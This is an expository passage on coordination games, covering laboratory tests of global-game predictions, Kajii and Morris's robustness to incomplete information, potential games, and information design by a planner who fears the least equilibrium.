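The subjects were 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. In each of 16 rounds, they made ten choices between a safe payment T and a risky action. The risky action paid Y if enough people in the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. Y was random between 10 and 90, and the number of people needed fell as Y rose. In most sessions, the number needed was 15 at Y = 20, nine at Y = 44 and five at Y = 60. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each person saw a private signal within 10 points of Y.

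More than 90% of subjects' strategies had a cutoff and avoided dominated actions. For first-time subjects in those sessions, the table compares the average cutoffs in the last four rounds of each stage with the predictions.

| | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the highest payoffs | 20 | 50 |
| Global game with these private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Global game as noise vanishes | 44 | 64 |
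| Take the risk only if success is certain | 76 | 76 |
| Observed with public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Observed with private information | 42.0 | 57.0 |

The global game predicted behaviour well with private signals and T = 20. With T = 50, people took the risk much more often than it predicted. Changes in T and in the number of people needed moved the cutoffs in the predicted direction. Under public information, none of the standard refinements fitted behaviour as well as the assumption that each person expected every other person to take the risk with probability 2/3. However, Heinemann and colleagues chose that number after seeing the data.

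Public information did not produce the erratic outcomes that multiple equilibria might cause. In 24 of the 26 stages with public information, a single value of Y separated all the failures of the risky action from all the successes. Cutoffs varied between groups about as much with public information as with private information.

A later experiment contradicts the theory more directly. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) had pairs of students choose between a safe payoff of 0 and a risky action costing 18. The risky action returned θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was positive and both students chose it. When θ is known, the most profitable cutoff for taking the risky action is 18 and the risk-dominant one is 36.

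| Standard deviation of signal noise | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

As signals became precise, play moved towards the efficient cutoff, not the risk-dominant one. Szkup and Trevino asked further subjects about their beliefs and found that those with precise signals were too optimistic that their partner would take the risk, while those with noisy signals were too pessimistic. The optimism raised earnings. With a standard deviation of 1, subjects earned 34.5 on average, compared with 23.6 if they had followed the theory.

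Helland, Iachan and colleagues also found that noisier signals made people more cautious, although the theory predicted that people in their game would take the risky action more often. Heinemann's *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (2024) found that, in games with asymmetric players, a simple rule predicted choices better than the global game did. Under this rule, a player chooses the action that would be best if every possible share of other players taking the risk were equally likely. The theory's predictions about payoffs have therefore held up better than its predictions about information, and the tendency towards efficient play counts against risk dominance as a description of what people do when noise is very small.

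### Robustness to incomplete information

Global games consider one kind of doubt, in which players' errors are independent of θ. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, allow any kind, provided that it is rare. A game of incomplete information is ε-close to a game with known payoffs if its payoffs are the same as in that game with probability at least 1 − ε. An equilibrium of the game with known payoffs is *robust to incomplete information* if, for every δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that every ε-close game has an equilibrium in which players take the original equilibrium actions with probability at least 1 − δ.

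Neither equilibrium of the investment game is robust at every θ between 0 and 1. The following example for θ = 0.4 adapts an idea of Ariel Rubinstein's. Chance draws a number n, which is 0 with probability 0.01, and each later number is 99% as likely as the one before it. If n = 0, θ is −1 and investing is a very bad choice. Otherwise θ is 0.4. Player 1 recognises n = 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

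1. Player 1 stays out when n = 0.
2. Player 2, when n is 0 or 1, considers 0 slightly more likely and so expects player 1 to stay out with a probability above one half. Player 2 stays out too.
3. Player 1, when n is 1 or 2, knows that θ is 0.4. But player 1 considers 1 slightly more likely than 2, and player 2 stays out if n = 1. Investing at θ = 0.4 requires a probability of at least 0.6 that the other player invests, so player 1 stays out.

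The same step repeats for every later n, so nobody ever invests, even though θ is 0.4 with probability 0.99. "Both invest" is therefore not robust at θ = 0.4, although it is a strict equilibrium. Trembles that are independent across players cannot eliminate investment in this way, because they do not create a chain of types who each have a reason to worry about the next.

Doubts in the other direction do not spread. Suppose θ is 2 instead of −1 when n = 0. When n is 1 or 2, player 1 may expect player 2 to invest with a probability of about 0.503, which is less than the 0.6 player 1 needs to invest, so staying out can continue from there on. At θ = 0.6, the result is reversed, and only a rare reason to invest spreads.

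Kajii and Morris prove a general result of this kind. Suppose each player i is willing to play their part in an equilibrium whenever they believe with probability at least pᵢ that all the others will play theirs. If the pᵢ add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. Each pᵢ is θ for "both stay out" and 1 − θ for "both invest", so "both stay out" is robust when θ is below 1/2 and "both invest" is robust when θ is above 1/2.

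The proof uses *common p-belief*, a concept due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. An event is common p-belief if everyone considers it at least p likely, everyone considers it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on without end. As Morris and Shin explain, an event that is almost certain to occur is very likely to be common belief at levels pᵢ that add up to less than 1. Rare doubts can therefore destroy the common 0.6-belief that θ is 0.4, which is required for both players to invest. They can't destroy common 0.4-belief, which is enough for both to stay out.

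Some games have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris give an example whose only equilibrium is strict but not robust. Their example cannot have strategic complements. Milgrom and Roberts's result implies that a supermodular game with only one pure equilibrium has no other correlated equilibrium, and Kajii and Morris also show that an equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium.

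Some games with several equilibria and strategic complements lack a robust equilibrium, even when every global game selects the same one. Oyama and Takahashi (2011) show that this happens because global games require the noise to be independent of the state, which excludes some doubts that can upset an equilibrium.

### The potential of the investment game

A *potential* is a single function whose changes match each player's gain when that player alone switches actions. For the investment game with a known θ, it is

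| | Player 2 stays out | Player 2 invests |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 0 | θ − 1 |
| Player 1 invests | θ − 1 | 2θ − 1 |

Starting from the top left, where both stay out, the first investor changes the potential by θ − 1 and the second by θ, which is exactly what each gains from investing. Together they change it by 2θ − 1. If θ is between 0 and 1, the potential is therefore highest when both stay out if 2θ − 1 is negative and when both invest if it is positive, so the switch is again at θ = 1/2.

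Takashi Ui proved in 2001 that an equilibrium is robust, in a slightly weaker sense than Kajii and Morris's, if it alone maximises the potential. Mathieu Pram later showed that the two senses are equivalent if players in the nearby games may correlate their actions. The equilibrium that maximises the potential may not give players the highest payoffs. At θ = 0.4, for example, each player would get 0.4 if both invested, but the potential would be −0.2.

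Many games have no exact potential. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by 10, player 2's choices stay the same, but no single function matches both players' gains. A *monotone potential* allows for this and for larger mismatches. Roughly, whenever a player who cared only about the potential would move towards its maximum, the player's own payoff must also favour that move. According to *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026), Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 that in games with two actions and strategic complements, maximising a monotone potential is necessary as well as sufficient for an equilibrium to be robust. The theorem leaves open what characterises robustness in games with more actions.

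### When players already have private information

Kajii and Morris start from a game in which everyone knows the payoffs, while Morris and Ui start from one in which players already have private information. Morris and Ui then consider nearby games, in which players' beliefs about payoffs, about each other's beliefs and so on are approximately the same as in the original game. They also let players in the nearby games receive additional correlated signals, from which no individual player learns anything new about the state or the other players' types.

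Such signals can matter a great deal. In one example, two players want to match in one state and mismatch in another. They consider the states equally likely, so each has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the two of them do. A nearby game has a unique equilibrium, and in it the players almost always coordinate correctly, although neither can tell the states apart. No ordinary equilibrium of the original game comes close to this outcome.

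Strategic complements help here. Morris and Ui prove that in a supermodular game with a potential, an equilibrium is robust if it is the only one that maximises the expected potential. We can apply this to the five-type investment game, where each player has a separate type. If a and b are 1 for a player who invests and 0 otherwise, the potential is

a(t₁ − 1) + b(t₂ − 1) + ab.

The expected potential is 0.14 in both the low and high equilibria, as the symmetry of the game requires, and 0.10 in the middle one. Because the low and high equilibria tie, the theorem does not single out either. A subsidy of 0.02 for investing raises the expected potential to 0.152 in the low equilibrium and 0.168 in the high one, which makes the high equilibrium robust. A tax of 0.02 on investing would make the low one robust.

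The theorem does not require any type to have a dominant action. Morris and Ui illustrate it with a global game that has a limited set of possible signals and no dominance regions. Always choosing the risk-dominant action is still robust in this game, because nearby games can include types with dominant actions.

### A planner who fears the worst equilibrium

A planner who controls the players' information, such as a government that decides what to reveal about a project, can use the same chains of reasoning on purpose. A planner who wants people to invest but fears that they will settle on the least equilibrium should judge each way of releasing information by the least equilibrium that results. Morris and Ui report that Morris, Oyama and Takahashi characterised in 2024 what such a planner can achieve in games with two actions and strategic complements.

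Suppose θ is 1.2 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise. In the least equilibrium, players invest only when θ is 1.2 if the planner reveals it. If the planner reveals nothing, nobody invests, because the expected value of θ is 0.56, which is less than 1. In the greatest equilibrium, everyone invests under either policy, so a planner who trusted players to reach it would have no reason to design an information policy.

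The planner can do better with the numbered signals used above. Let n be 0 with probability 0.05, and let each later number be 95% as likely as the one before. The planner makes sure that θ is always 1.2 when n = 0 and spreads the remaining good cases evenly over the other values of n, where θ then averages about 0.526. Player 1 invests when n = 0 because investing is dominant. Every later type considers the lower of its two possible numbers slightly more likely, with a probability of about 0.513, and knows that the other player invests in that case. The gain from investing is therefore at least

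0.526 − 1 + 0.513 = 0.039.

Everyone invests in every equilibrium, even though θ is usually 0.4. The signals work by mixing good and bad cases, because if players knew that θ was 0.4, a probability of 0.513 would not be enough to make them invest. The planner can secure investment in all cases by making n = 0 rarer, as long as the average θ exceeds 1/2. Here, that means good cases must have a probability above 1/8.

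Morris, Oyama and Takahashi call the underlying condition *sequential obedience* and also use it to characterise global-game selections. The planner imagines recommending investment to players one at a time in a random order. Each player must be willing to invest while assuming that only those earlier in the order have invested. With two players and either order equally likely, each assigns probability 1/2 to the other coming first, so the average θ must exceed 1/2.

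### Can the right beliefs select anything?

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised a basic objection to selecting equilibria by changing information. They assumed that each action is dominant under some possible payoffs. Then, for any type and any of its rationalizable actions, there is another type with almost the same beliefs, up to any finite level we choose, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. A modeller who can observe only finitely many levels of belief, and those imprecisely, cannot rule out either type.

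The numbered chain illustrates this at θ = 0.4, where global games and robustness both select staying out. Let n be 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on, and let θ be 2 when n = 0 and 0.4 otherwise. Each type that is unsure of n considers the lower of its two numbers twice as likely as the higher, so it comes to expect the other player to invest with probability at least 2/3. This exceeds the required 0.6, so everyone invests. When n is 99 or 100, player 1 knows that θ is 0.4, knows that player 2 knows it, and so on for 99 levels. In the earlier chain, where θ was −1 at n = 0, player 1 had the same 99 levels of knowledge at those values of n but had to stay out.

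One reply is that the two chains differ in how common the unusual payoffs are. To make players invest at θ = 0.4, a chain like this needs n = 0 to have a probability above 1/3, so that each type considers the lower of its two possible numbers likely enough. Staying out, however, can spread from an arbitrarily rare event. By Kajii and Morris's theorem, staying out is robust at θ = 0.4, so no other design can make players invest when the unusual payoffs are arbitrarily rare. The prior probability that a player in the new chain sees 99 or 100 is also only about 1 in 10³⁰.

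A second reply is that agreement at finitely many levels may not make two types close. In both chains, players eventually doubt that others share their beliefs, even if only at the hundredth level. Monderer and Samet show that players can still play a strict equilibrium wherever the payoffs are common p-belief for p close enough to 1. If we count types as close only in this more demanding sense, nearby types can still play either strict equilibrium. But then small doubts do not select between the two, so this reply preserves both extremes but gives up the global-game prediction.

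The objection affects predictions only for types that have more than one rationalizable action. In the five-type game, only type 0.5 does, so small changes in beliefs cannot make any other type switch actions.

The strength of the first reply depends on whether the prior describes real frequencies. If similar projects come up year after year, players can learn how often the payoffs are unusual, and it makes sense to require that doubts be rare. In a one-off crisis, nobody can observe how often θ would have been 2, and a modeller who assumes that such cases are rare rules out the beliefs that would have selected the other equilibrium.
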